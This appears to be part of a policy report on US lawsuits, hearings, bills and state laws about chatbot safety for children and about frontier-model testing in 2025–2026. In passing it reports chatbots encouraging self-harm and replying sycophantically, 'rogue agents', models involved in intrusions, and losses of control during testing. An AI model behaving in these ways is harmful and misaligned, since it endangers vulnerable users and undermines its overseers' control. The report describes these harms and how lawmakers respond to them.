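| Aug 2025 | 44 attorneys general | Warning letter | Sexual conversations with children | No clear demand | An end to the conduct |
| Sept 2025 | FTC | Power to study an industry | Effects on children | Questions about testing | Information |
| Dec 2025 | 42 attorneys general | Warning letter | Sycophantic and delusional replies | Tests before release, outside audits | Voluntary commitments |
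| 1 June 2026 | Florida | Consumer, product-liability, negligence and nuisance law | Suicide, violence, dependence, children's data | Inadequate testing alleged | Penalties, damages, injunction |
| 12 June 2026 | 42 states | Subpoena | Treatment of minors and older people, data, advertising | Algorithm design, safety policies | Documents |
| 3 Aug 2026 | 15 attorneys general | Letter threatening consumer and privacy claims | Hugging Face incident | Internal evaluations | Records kept, some tests stopped |
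| 24 Aug 2026 | Alabama | Subpoena | Hugging Face incident | Oversight and safeguards | Response to the investigation |
| Oct 2026 (reported) | FTC | Consumer-protection subpoenas | Safety incidents, privacy | Safeguards | Documents, testimony |
| 14 Oct 2026 | Eight states | Mainly consumer law | Harm to children and adults, rogue agents | Inadequate testing alleged; separate count in Iowa | Penalties, safeguards |
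| 12 Nov 2026 | Four nonprofits | Unfair-competition law | Intrusions, catastrophic risk | Development itself | A freeze |
| 16 Nov 2026 | California | Unfair-competition and nuisance law | Losses of control during testing | Training and test environments | Abatement, injunction, penalties |

### Which harm brought the wider scrutiny

The child-safety cases may have prepared the way for what followed. States were asking for pre-deployment testing by December 2025. By June 2026, Florida had cited both GPT-4o's rushed testing and the danger of human extinction in the same complaint, and 42 states were asking about OpenAI's safety policies. All of this came before the incident at Hugging Face. In October, the eight states added rogue agents to a case that was mostly about ChatGPT.

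Some of the same people were involved in both efforts. Matthew Platkin was New Jersey's attorney general when his office helped lead the December letter about sycophancy. By November 2026 he was in private practice and representing the nonprofits that want to freeze frontier development. Another of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Heat Initiative is also one of the plaintiffs, which shows that at least one child-safety group now sees frontier development as part of its concern.

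However, the hacking incidents alone could also explain the timing of the scrutiny. States have investigated large data breaches for years, and they would probably have looked into a break-in at a technology company even without the earlier concerns about child safety. Fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI within weeks and relied on the incident alone. Bonta's argument about test environments would also be much the same without the children's cases.

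The lists of signatories allow a rough comparison. Of the 15 states that signed the August 2026 letter about the hacking, 11 had signed the December 2025 letter about sycophancy. That looks like a strong connection until one notices that 38 of the 50 states had signed the December letter, so about 11 of any 15 states would have done so by chance. The hacking letter is a much better guide to who sued in October:

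| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 letter on sycophancy | 5 of 38 states sued (13%) | 3 of 12 sued (25%) |
| August 2026 letter on hacking | 6 of 15 states sued (40%) | 2 of 35 sued (6%) |

These numbers are small, and party politics could explain much of the pattern, because Republicans signed the hacking letter and brought seven of the eight suits. The states' shared lawyers may also have approached only some attorneys general. So the comparison cannot prove that the July incident caused the suits, but it also doesn't support the idea that the states most concerned about sycophancy in 2025 were the ones that sued.

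The October and November state suits named only OpenAI, which had faced both claims of harm to users and a hacking incident. Character.AI faced some of the earliest and most serious claims about children but had no hacking incident. Its cases led to a ban on open-ended chat for minors, private settlements and a suit by Kentucky, but not to a comparable dispute over how it contains its models. Anthropic's models were involved in intrusions, but the company has not been the focus of the litigation over suicides. The FTC still subpoenaed it, and the nonprofits sued it.

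The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI is larger and better known than Anthropic or Character.AI, the break-in at Hugging Face may have been worse than Anthropic's incidents, and Character.AI had less frontier development to investigate. But the pattern suggests that hacking was enough to prompt federal questions about a developer's safeguards, and that harm to children made a state lawsuit more likely.

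The two kinds of harm probably led to different kinds of scrutiny. Even without the July incident, the states would have had reasons to ask what OpenAI rewarded in post-training and how it tested conversations about suicide. But they would have had much less reason to ask whether a test environment could contain an agent, or whether a model should help build its successor. Investigators might still have asked about containment without the children's cases, but they would have had fewer injured consumers to point to and less public evidence about how OpenAI decides to release a model.

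The October suits bring child safety and frontier development into the same settlement talks, which could help the states make progress on either subject or lead them to trade one for the other. OpenAI could offer stronger protections for teenagers, which parents understand and an auditor can check, in exchange for the states dropping their claims about agents. An attorney general who had campaigned on protecting children might consider that a success. California would find that deal harder to accept because its case is about the testing.

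## What hearings and Congress have done

Since 2025, Congress has been discussing several federal proposals that would let states keep their laws protecting children from chatbots but not their laws on how companies develop advanced models. Bereaved parents, who have had a large part in this debate, asked Congress for both safety testing and age checks. The chatbot bill that has moved furthest would require age checks but not testing.

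### The hearing of September 2025

On 16 September 2025, three parents and two experts testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The parents were Matthew Raine, Megan Garcia and a Texas mother who had sued Character.AI as Jane Doe. Robbie Torney spoke for Common Sense Media and Mitch Prinstein for the American Psychological Association. Hawley had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to come or send someone, but no company took part, according to the official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025).

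Many of the witnesses' requests were for product changes. Garcia wanted age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Torney (2025) asked for age checks and limits on minors' access to companion features, including those in general-purpose assistants. Prinstein wanted chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human and to stop calling themselves therapists. Raine wanted ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide with minors at all.

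All five also wanted companies to test their chatbots for safety. Doe asked for outside certification before release. Prinstein (2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*) called for independent tests of harm to young people's psychological and social development, and for enough openness about training data for auditors to check it. Raine (2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*) said OpenAI should guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o. In written answers a month later (Raine, 2025, *Questions for the Record*), he urged Congress to "mandate the safety testing OpenAI chose to skip".

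Senator Katie Britt then asked each witness for the one thing that would help most. Doe and Garcia began with testing before release. Raine called parental controls the "very, very minimum" and said he would not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son. Torney chose age checks and a ban on companions for minors, and none of Prinstein's four suggestions concerned testing. The experts may have named what they thought Congress could pass. The parents focused more on how companies build and release their models than on parental controls.

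They wanted tests of how a chatbot treats a person. Nobody at the hearing asked for tests of hacking or weapons. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, mentioned that he and Hawley had worked on a broad framework for overseeing AI, but he told the witnesses that the chatbot problem required action "on its own as a separate issue".

Common Sense Media had already done its own testing, using accounts that posed as teenagers. Torney reported that Meta AI responded appropriately in only about one in five conversations that clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. He added in written answers (*Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, 2025) that companies' terms of service leave independent testers unsure of their legal position. A law that only required companies to test would not remove that uncertainty.

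Garcia also wanted companies to release their research. She said her lawyers had read her son's last messages but she had not been allowed to, because Character Technologies claimed the messages were trade secrets. Two days after the hearing, Sen. Josh Hawley demanded documents about chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

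On 18 November 2025, an oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on the benefits and risks of chatbots. It heard from two psychiatrists, Marlynn Wei and John Torous, and the privacy researcher Jennifer King.

### Three bills with one sponsor

Within six weeks of the Senate hearing, Hawley had sponsored three bills, each with a Democrat. He and Blumenthal sponsor the GUARD Act, which concerns children and chatbots, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which concerns the most advanced models. He and Richard Durbin of Illinois sponsor the AI LEAD Act, which concerns lawsuits.

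The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Hawley's revised text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), would also require age verification. The bill would help most clearly in a case like Sewell Setzer's. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, a general assistant. The ban in the bill Hawley originally introduced covered chatbots designed to simulate friendship or emotional interaction, and OpenAI could argue that it did not design ChatGPT for that.

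The bill's criminal penalties could have more effect on training. They apply to companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or others, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Sen. Josh Hawley's office, 2026). In the bill's original version, a company committed an offence if it knew of such a risk or recklessly disregarded it. That standard would give a developer a reason to fix a model that had failed a test, but it might also discourage the developer from running the test, unless courts treated ignorance of an obvious danger as reckless.

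The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, resolving the question now before Judge Schulman in San Francisco. According to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a plaintiff could win by showing that the developer designed the system without reasonable care, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express warranty, or sold a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. None of these grounds explicitly requires safety testing, but a developer that skipped an ordinary safety test would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

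Doe told the senators that Character.AI had forced her family into private arbitration under a contract that capped the company's liability at $100. One clause of the bill would address such contracts by making terms unenforceable if they waive a user's rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the act would cover suits filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier, and thinks this could be unfair to defendants. Families already in court might have to file again to benefit. They could still use state law, because the act would displace it only where the two conflict, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains.

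Only the Risk Evaluation Act would require testing. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a programme, and any developer that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model would have to take part before releasing it. The department could ask for the model's code, weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the fine for noncompliance at $1 million a day or more. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, about 0.04% of the value that Florida's complaint gives for OpenAI, so the ban on release is the stronger threat.

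The programme would test models for dangers such as escaping human control or helping an enemy build weapons. It would give the government access to GPT-4o's successors, but would not specifically require testers to check how those models talk to a suicidal teenager. The act would not cover a small companion app company that had never trained a model of that size.

| | GUARD Act | AI LEAD Act | Risk Evaluation Act |
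|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Chatbot companies | Developers, and some companies that use their models | Developers above a computing threshold |
| Main duty | Age checks, disclosures, no companions for minors | Reasonable care in design, adequate warnings | Submit models to the Department of Energy |
| Testing before release | Not required | Not required, but relevant to reasonable care | Required |
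| Adults | Disclosures only | Covered | Covered indirectly |
| Enforcement | Criminal and other penalties | Suits by individuals, states and the US attorney general | Ban on release, daily fines |
| Last recorded step | On the Senate calendar, May 2026 | Introduced, with no further step by late August 2026 | In committee, with no action by June 2026 |

The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026. The Risk Evaluation Act stalled even though it has the same two lead sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat. It went to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, has generally opposed regulating AI. The choice of committee doesn't explain why the AI LEAD Act also stalled, because that bill went to Judiciary, like the GUARD Act. The simplest explanation is that large developers find a ban on AI companions for minors easier to accept than federal testing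 or a new right to sue.

The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the GUARD Act unanimously, but civil-liberties and privacy groups say its language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. If "companion" included any chatbot that responds warmly, a teenager could lose access to a useful assistant, and every adult would have to prove their age to use one. But a narrow definition would leave out the kind of product Adam Raine used.

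Two days before the vote, Cruz and three colleagues from both parties introduced a milder alternative, the CHATBOT Act, which would require "family accounts" that let parents control how children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes it as an early test of whether Congress can write rules that survive First Amendment challenges, which have defeated many state laws on children's safety online. Neither the CHATBOT Act nor the GUARD Act would open a developer's training to inspection.

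This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then will lapse. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills without Durbin, who is retiring.

### A draft that joins the two subjects

On 18 March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had attended the parents' hearing, released a nearly 300-page draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to MeriTalk, the draft would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and require certain developers to submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing. Under the duty of care, chatbot developers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm connected with how a chatbot works. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* traces the children's provisions to the Kids Online Safety Act, an earlier social media bill that Blackburn wrote with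 Blumenthal.

A chatbot developer under this duty might have to change its reward signals if it could foresee that they would lead a model to encourage self-harm. The draft therefore affects training in two ways. As MeriTalk describes it, the government would test advanced systems under a separate, risk-based framework, and a company could pass those tests with a model that handled distressed users badly.

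Blackburn presented the draft as an answer to President Trump's call for a federal law to replace state rules. That explains why a bill about children would also cover frontier models, since Congress would need federal rules on both subjects if it displaced the state laws on them.

### The bargain over preemption

Under preemption, federal law overrides state law. Many AI companies want it because a developer trains one model for the whole country, and fifty sets of testing rules could be expensive and contradictory. Opponents say Congress has passed few rules, so preemption might remove state laws without replacing them. At the September 2025 hearing, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked whether any witness thought it was a good idea to stop states from regulating AI, and none did.

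In mid-2025 Cruz had already promoted a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Blackburn negotiated a five-year version that exempted laws on children's safety online, provided that they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety advocates feared that companies would use this condition to challenge the laws the exemption was meant to protect. Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day, and on 1 July the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

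On 11 December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order, directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws his administration considered onerous, and asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would displace state AI laws except those on child safety. A draft leaked in November did not include that exception.

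The exception limits only what the advisers may recommend to Congress. It does not stop the task force from challenging a child-safety law, though such a challenge would make the administration look inconsistent. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so that decision belongs to Congress and the courts.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft, the Great American AI Act, that draws the line elsewhere. For three years it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one, Roll Call (2026) reported. The two approaches agree about simple cases and disagree about the ones that matter most here:

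| A state law that requires... | Child-safety exception in the order | House draft |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks on companion chatbots | Spared | Spared, as a rule about use |
| A crisis protocol for users of all ages | Doubtful, because it also covers adults | Probably spared |
| Tests, before release, of how a model answers suicidal teenagers | Probably spared | Could be displaced, as a rule about development |
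| A published plan for preventing catastrophic harm | Not spared | Probably displaced |

An exception for child safety can thus protect the age check without protecting the frontier law. It also does little for adults. The House draft treats adults and children alike, but it puts the testing that the parents asked for at risk. A state could try to avoid this problem by requiring companies to test a finished chatbot before offering it to teenagers, and calling that a rule about deployment. Developers would probably dispute that description if they had to retrain the model to pass.

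The families' lawsuits look safer under the House draft because ordinary product-liability and negligence law, which applies to ladders and cars as well as chatbots, does not "specifically" regulate AI development. Blackburn's draft goes further and would preserve state attorneys general's power to enforce child protections and hold developers liable for defective designs, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal 'Framework'* (2026).

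The House draft would replace states' own rules on AI development with some federal ones. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its federal testing programme would be voluntary (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). By Trahan's own account, the draft would also override a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data. Those summaries would be too general to show what a reward model favoured, but they are among the few details about training that companies have had to disclose publicly.

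Unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft's freeze on state laws, and an AI-safety group told Roll Call that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Another House bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July.

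By September the most serious negotiations were in the Senate, between Cruz, Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the terms. Developers of the most capable models would have to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

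### Who lobbies with whom

The parents work with organisations that have different aims. Common Sense Media focuses on children. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit first known for criticising social media, has advised the lawyers in Garcia's and the Raines' suits and also campaigns on wider AI risks. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which are concerned about advanced AI, opposed the 2025 moratorium alongside children's groups. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed growing common ground between child-safety and AI-safety advocates after the September hearing.

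Some people belong to both camps, such as Dawn Hawkins, who chairs the Digital Childhood Alliance and directs "AI Safety and Digital Dignity" at a consultancy, according to her statement to the subcommittee. Hawley also entered into the record a survey on AI by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. These allies bring Republicans into a regulation debate they might otherwise avoid.

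The industry is divided too. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favour a national framework over separate state rules. Meta has funded its own committees. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

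Children's groups sometimes cooperate with the companies. In January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI agreed to combine their rival California ballot measures on children and AI. But nine months later, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. Semafor reported in September that frontier developers and advocacy groups were both giving congressional staff comments on the unpublished draft of the Senate bill.

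### What the alliances changed

The best evidence of child-safety advocates' influence comes from the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws. Child-safety objections led to an exception in the 2025 moratorium, and when advocates rejected its wording, Blackburn withdrew her support and the moratorium failed. The final text of Trump's order included a child-safety exception that the leaked draft did not. Governors, state attorneys general and musicians worried about imitations of their voices had pressed on the same points, so the advocates share the credit. But lawmakers would probably not have written an exception for children if nobody had been defending state child-safety laws.

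The parents' effect on the GUARD Act is harder to judge, but they probably did more to get chatbots onto the agenda than to change votes. Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide* says families' testimony drove the unanimous vote, and Sen. Richard Blumenthal's office quotes him thanking the parents in the room, but politicians have every reason to credit grieving families. Durbin had told the same parents in September that the committee had voted unanimously on children's online safety before, when few senators had heard of companion chatbots.

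A common objection to such alliances is that they use child safety to advance other aims, and the objection has some merit. Hawley's first exhibit at the hearing was a chatbot's criticism of the Bible, which may upset a religious family but is a much weaker basis for a law than encouragement to self-harm. Blackburn combined her protections for children with provisions on copyright and the repeal of Section 230. AI companies can offer an exception for children to make preemption easier to accept. Groups worried about catastrophic risk can likewise cite a teenager's suicide to support tests for biological weapons that would not have prevented it.

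The reply to this objection is that the parents themselves asked for testing, and that Raine's complaint concerns the same release decision that worries people who study more extreme dangers. If OpenAI did cut short its tests of GPT-4o to beat a competitor, a rule against doing so could protect both teenagers and the wider public. This reply answers the objection to rules about how a company decides to release a model, but it does not justify every test in the same bill. Tests for weapons or hacking have to be justified by evidence about those dangers.

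The two causes can also compete. Cruz cancelled a legislative committee session scheduled for before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. By September he was working with Klobuchar, who had questioned the parents a year earlier, on catastrophic risks from biological and nuclear threats. Klobuchar insists that developers must work with government experts to test their models. As reported, those tests would be for catastrophic risks, and the GUARD Act doesn't require any testing. Even if Congress passed both bills, it might still not require anyone to test how a model responds to a suicidal teenager.

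## Which laws require testing, and whom they bind

States and foreign governments have moved faster than Congress, and most of their laws fall into two groups. Chatbot laws protect users during conversations, usually by requiring notices and crisis referrals. Frontier AI laws require developers to explain how they test for disasters that could kill dozens of people. California's Adam's Law, whose main duties begin in July 2027, comes closest to the safety testing that the parents asked the Senate for, though it covers only children.

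### Notices and crisis protocols

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

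SB 243 does not require operators to test whether the protocol works. From July 2027 they must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, but that count doesn't show what else the chatbot said in those conversations. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, so such a report would have made it look diligent.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, similarly makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation", according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). The attorney general enforces the law, and fines of up to $15,000 a day help pay for suicide prevention, WSHU (2025) reported. Washington and Oregon followed in 2026 with laws that also rely on disclosures and crisis protocols.

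Utah's 2025 law on chatbots that offer something like therapy, by contrast, makes testing optional. A supplier can gain a legal defence by keeping a written safety policy that includes testing before release. The testing must meet a demanding standard, checking that the chatbot poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist would. The law does not cover a general assistant that nobody presents as a therapist.

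### Which definitions cover ChatGPT

Whether these laws apply to a general assistant depends on a few words in each definition:

| Rule | Deciding words | Does it cover ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 and Adam's Law | "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Probably |
| New York, 2025 | "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" | Open to dispute |
| New York, 2026 | "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" | Almost certainly |
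| California ballot proposal, 2026 | "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" | Almost certainly |

California's SB 243 defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do. A company that markets its chatbot for homework is still covered if the product can also sustain a relationship with a teenager. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims likewise concludes that a chatbot's purpose does not settle whether it is covered, unless an exemption applies. The main exemption is for a bot "used only for" tasks such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. People use ChatGPT for all of these tasks, but also for other purposes.

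New York's 2025 definition covers a system only if it remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT fits this exclusion, or that it does not ask emotional questions unprompted. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition slightly broader because it does not mention memory or unsolicited prompts.

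New York largely closed this gap a year later. Its 2026 law exempts assistants for customer service, efficiency, research or technical help only if they cannot discuss anything else, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). A general assistant can discuss almost anything, so it does not qualify for the exemption.

### Why Newsom vetoed AB 1064

On the day he signed SB 243, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. As introduced, AB 1064 would have made developers classify their systems by how much they could harm children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The state Senate narrowed it to companion chatbots and the most serious kinds of behaviour (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025). The final version would have barred children's access to companion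 chatbots unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*.

Newsom said he supported the goal but feared that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. His concern had a technical basis, because a language model assigns some probability to almost any sentence, and every model therefore fails if "capable" means that a harmful reply is possible at all.

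The word "foreseeably" might have softened this. A court could have read it to cover only failures that competent testing would reveal, which would have given companies a strong reason to test. But they would not have known how much testing was enough until somebody sued, and some would probably have excluded minors instead. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors the next month without such a law.

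### The ballot measure and its auditors

The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, 2026), a joint ballot measure from OpenAI and Common Sense Media in January 2026, would have required companies to assess risks before making a chatbot available to children and at least once a year afterwards. Companies would also have had to undergo annual independent audits. The attorney general's rules for those audits would have had to set standards for red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke failures) and require auditors to test "actual system outputs" through controlled accounts.

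An outside auditor would therefore have had to talk to the chatbot as well as read the company's paperwork. But the measure's definition of severe harm covered only significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. A company could have left a teenager's delusions out of its assessment if they led to no such injury.

Enforcement was also weaker than in Common Sense Media's earlier proposal, which had let individuals sue. Under the merged version, only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, as Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported. Penalties were $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and other organisations urged OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it was too narrow, limited families' ability to sue and let companies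 write their own rules. The text preserved individual suits for actual harm under other state laws, but did not extend that protection to class actions.

The legislature enacted the main ideas instead. On 31 August OpenAI endorsed SB 1119, a bill by Senator Steve Padilla. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, linked it to the company's work on the ballot measure and said OpenAI strongly supported provisions including risk checks before release and independent audits. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September, along with 12 others on children's safety online, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. The act is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine.

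### What Adam's Law requires before release

From 1 July 2027, an operator must complete a risk assessment before it offers Californians a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The text published by CalMatters (2026) lists the harms to children that the assessment must cover:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child";
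- highly offensive intrusions on privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

For each of these, the operator must summarise "the results of any evaluation", describe its methods and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. An operator that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. The operator must then take reasonable measures to reduce the risks it found.

Because of the word "any", a company might argue that it has to summarise only the evaluations it chose to run, and that if it ran none there is nothing to summarise. The rest of the section weakens that argument, because an operator can hardly describe its methodology for evaluating each harm without having one. But the law sets no minimum number or length of conversations and no pass mark, so a company that tested only single prompts, as the Raines say OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could probably comply.

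The phrase "a reasonable child" may also limit the assessment. Children already prone to paranoia or depression are among those a chatbot is most likely to harm, but a company could argue that a reasonable child would have been unaffected. The law doesn't apply the "reasonable child" standard to physical harm, so the assessment would have to cover suicide whatever the child's history.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have counted as a substantial modification under the law, so OpenAI would have had to assess its effects on children before releasing it. Having to address severe psychological harm in writing might have exposed the lack of a sycophancy test, but a weak test would still have missed the problem.

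### Behaviour, training and the limits on use

Operators that admit minors must also take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from engaging in 14 kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health or safety concern, simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The California State Senate's press release presents this list as building on AB 1064, which would have required that a chatbot not be foreseeably capable of such behaviour. Companies now have to take reasonable measures against it instead.

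These are largely products of post-training, but the law does not regulate training. An operator can comply by retraining the model, adding a filter or changing the system prompt, as long as the measure is reasonable. The law also requires that, by default, a minor's chatbot have no persistent memory or push notifications and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults. For users aged 16 and over, the law sets further conditions on memory, including controls that stop it from reinforcing earlier conversations on risky topics.

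Under the law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a linked parent, if this would not endanger the child, or give the child streamlined access to a crisis line. A parent whose account is not linked may hear nothing at that point. The requirement is less strict than Lecher's description, which says operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records would help a family in Megan Garcia's position, though the law does not expressly give parents access to the conversations.

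Under Adam's Law, a company can avoid the risk assessment by excluding minors. It must then check users' ages and publish how it does so, but it has no duty to test how its chatbot treats adults. The law would therefore have covered only two of the first eight coordinated ChatGPT cases. It can still help some adults indirectly, because a company that chooses not to determine users' ages must extend the behavioural protections to everyone.

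### What the auditors would check

Adam's Law requires operators of companion chatbots to have an independent audit every two years. The first is due by 1 January 2029, and a company that first offers a companion chatbot after that date must have the audit done before launch. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and which one applies depends on what happens to a separate bill, AB 1405, but the dates and the exemption are the same in both.

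The auditor gets access to the documents it reasonably needs and reports on whether the operator has followed its policies, including what tests the operator ran of its safeguards. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. Unlike the ballot measure, the law does not require the auditor to test the chatbot, so an auditor could accurately certify that a company had followed a poor testing plan.

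An operator must also commission an audit before releasing a substantial modification if the operator's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. A result like GPT-5.6 Sol's worse score on simulated self-harm conversations could therefore delay a release while an outside auditor reviewed the evidence. OpenAI might reply that the test was not specific to minors.

The rule also gives companies an unintended incentive to test superficially, because a company that tests thoroughly is more likely to find an increased risk and need an audit, which could delay its release. Regulators could reduce this incentive by treating a superficial assessment as a violation in itself.

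The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general receives a somewhat fuller summary and can request the report for cause, with reasonable redactions for trade secrets and privacy. The legislature removed three provisions that appeared in earlier drafts of SB 1119. These would have sent every report to the attorney general, had the attorney general publish an annual review, and let families seek punitive damages.

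Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently skipped an assessment for a chatbot with 100,000 young users in California, and a court counted all of them as affected, the maximum penalty would be $500 million. The company would argue that the missing assessment had not affected most of them. Families can sue over actual harm from failures in crisis response, default settings, notices and the behavioural safeguards, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit.

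### New York's ban on unsafe features

On 28 October 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B, which bars companies from offering 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked. The categories include pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and having lewd conversations with children, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months before the main duties in Adam's Law. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

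Bot Mutiny indicates that the New York bill covers design features at any point in a conversation, so a company would need multi-turn tests to be sure of complying. But New York does not require an assessment before release. It bans the result and lets companies decide how to avoid it.

A ban can be better than a weak testing duty, since a company cannot comply with a ban just by filing a report on a dangerous product. But a ban also requires developers to hand over less information before anyone is harmed, so the attorney general would usually learn about a faulty model from complaints or an investigation, after minors had already used it. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* includes a section on rulemaking, which might let the attorney general specify what precautions a company should take.

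MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes New York's 2026 legislative session as a shift from regulating AI developers to regulating how people use AI. The state's earlier RAISE Act regulates developers.

### Why one suicide is not a catastrophe

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate frontier developers. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply if the developer and its affiliates also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

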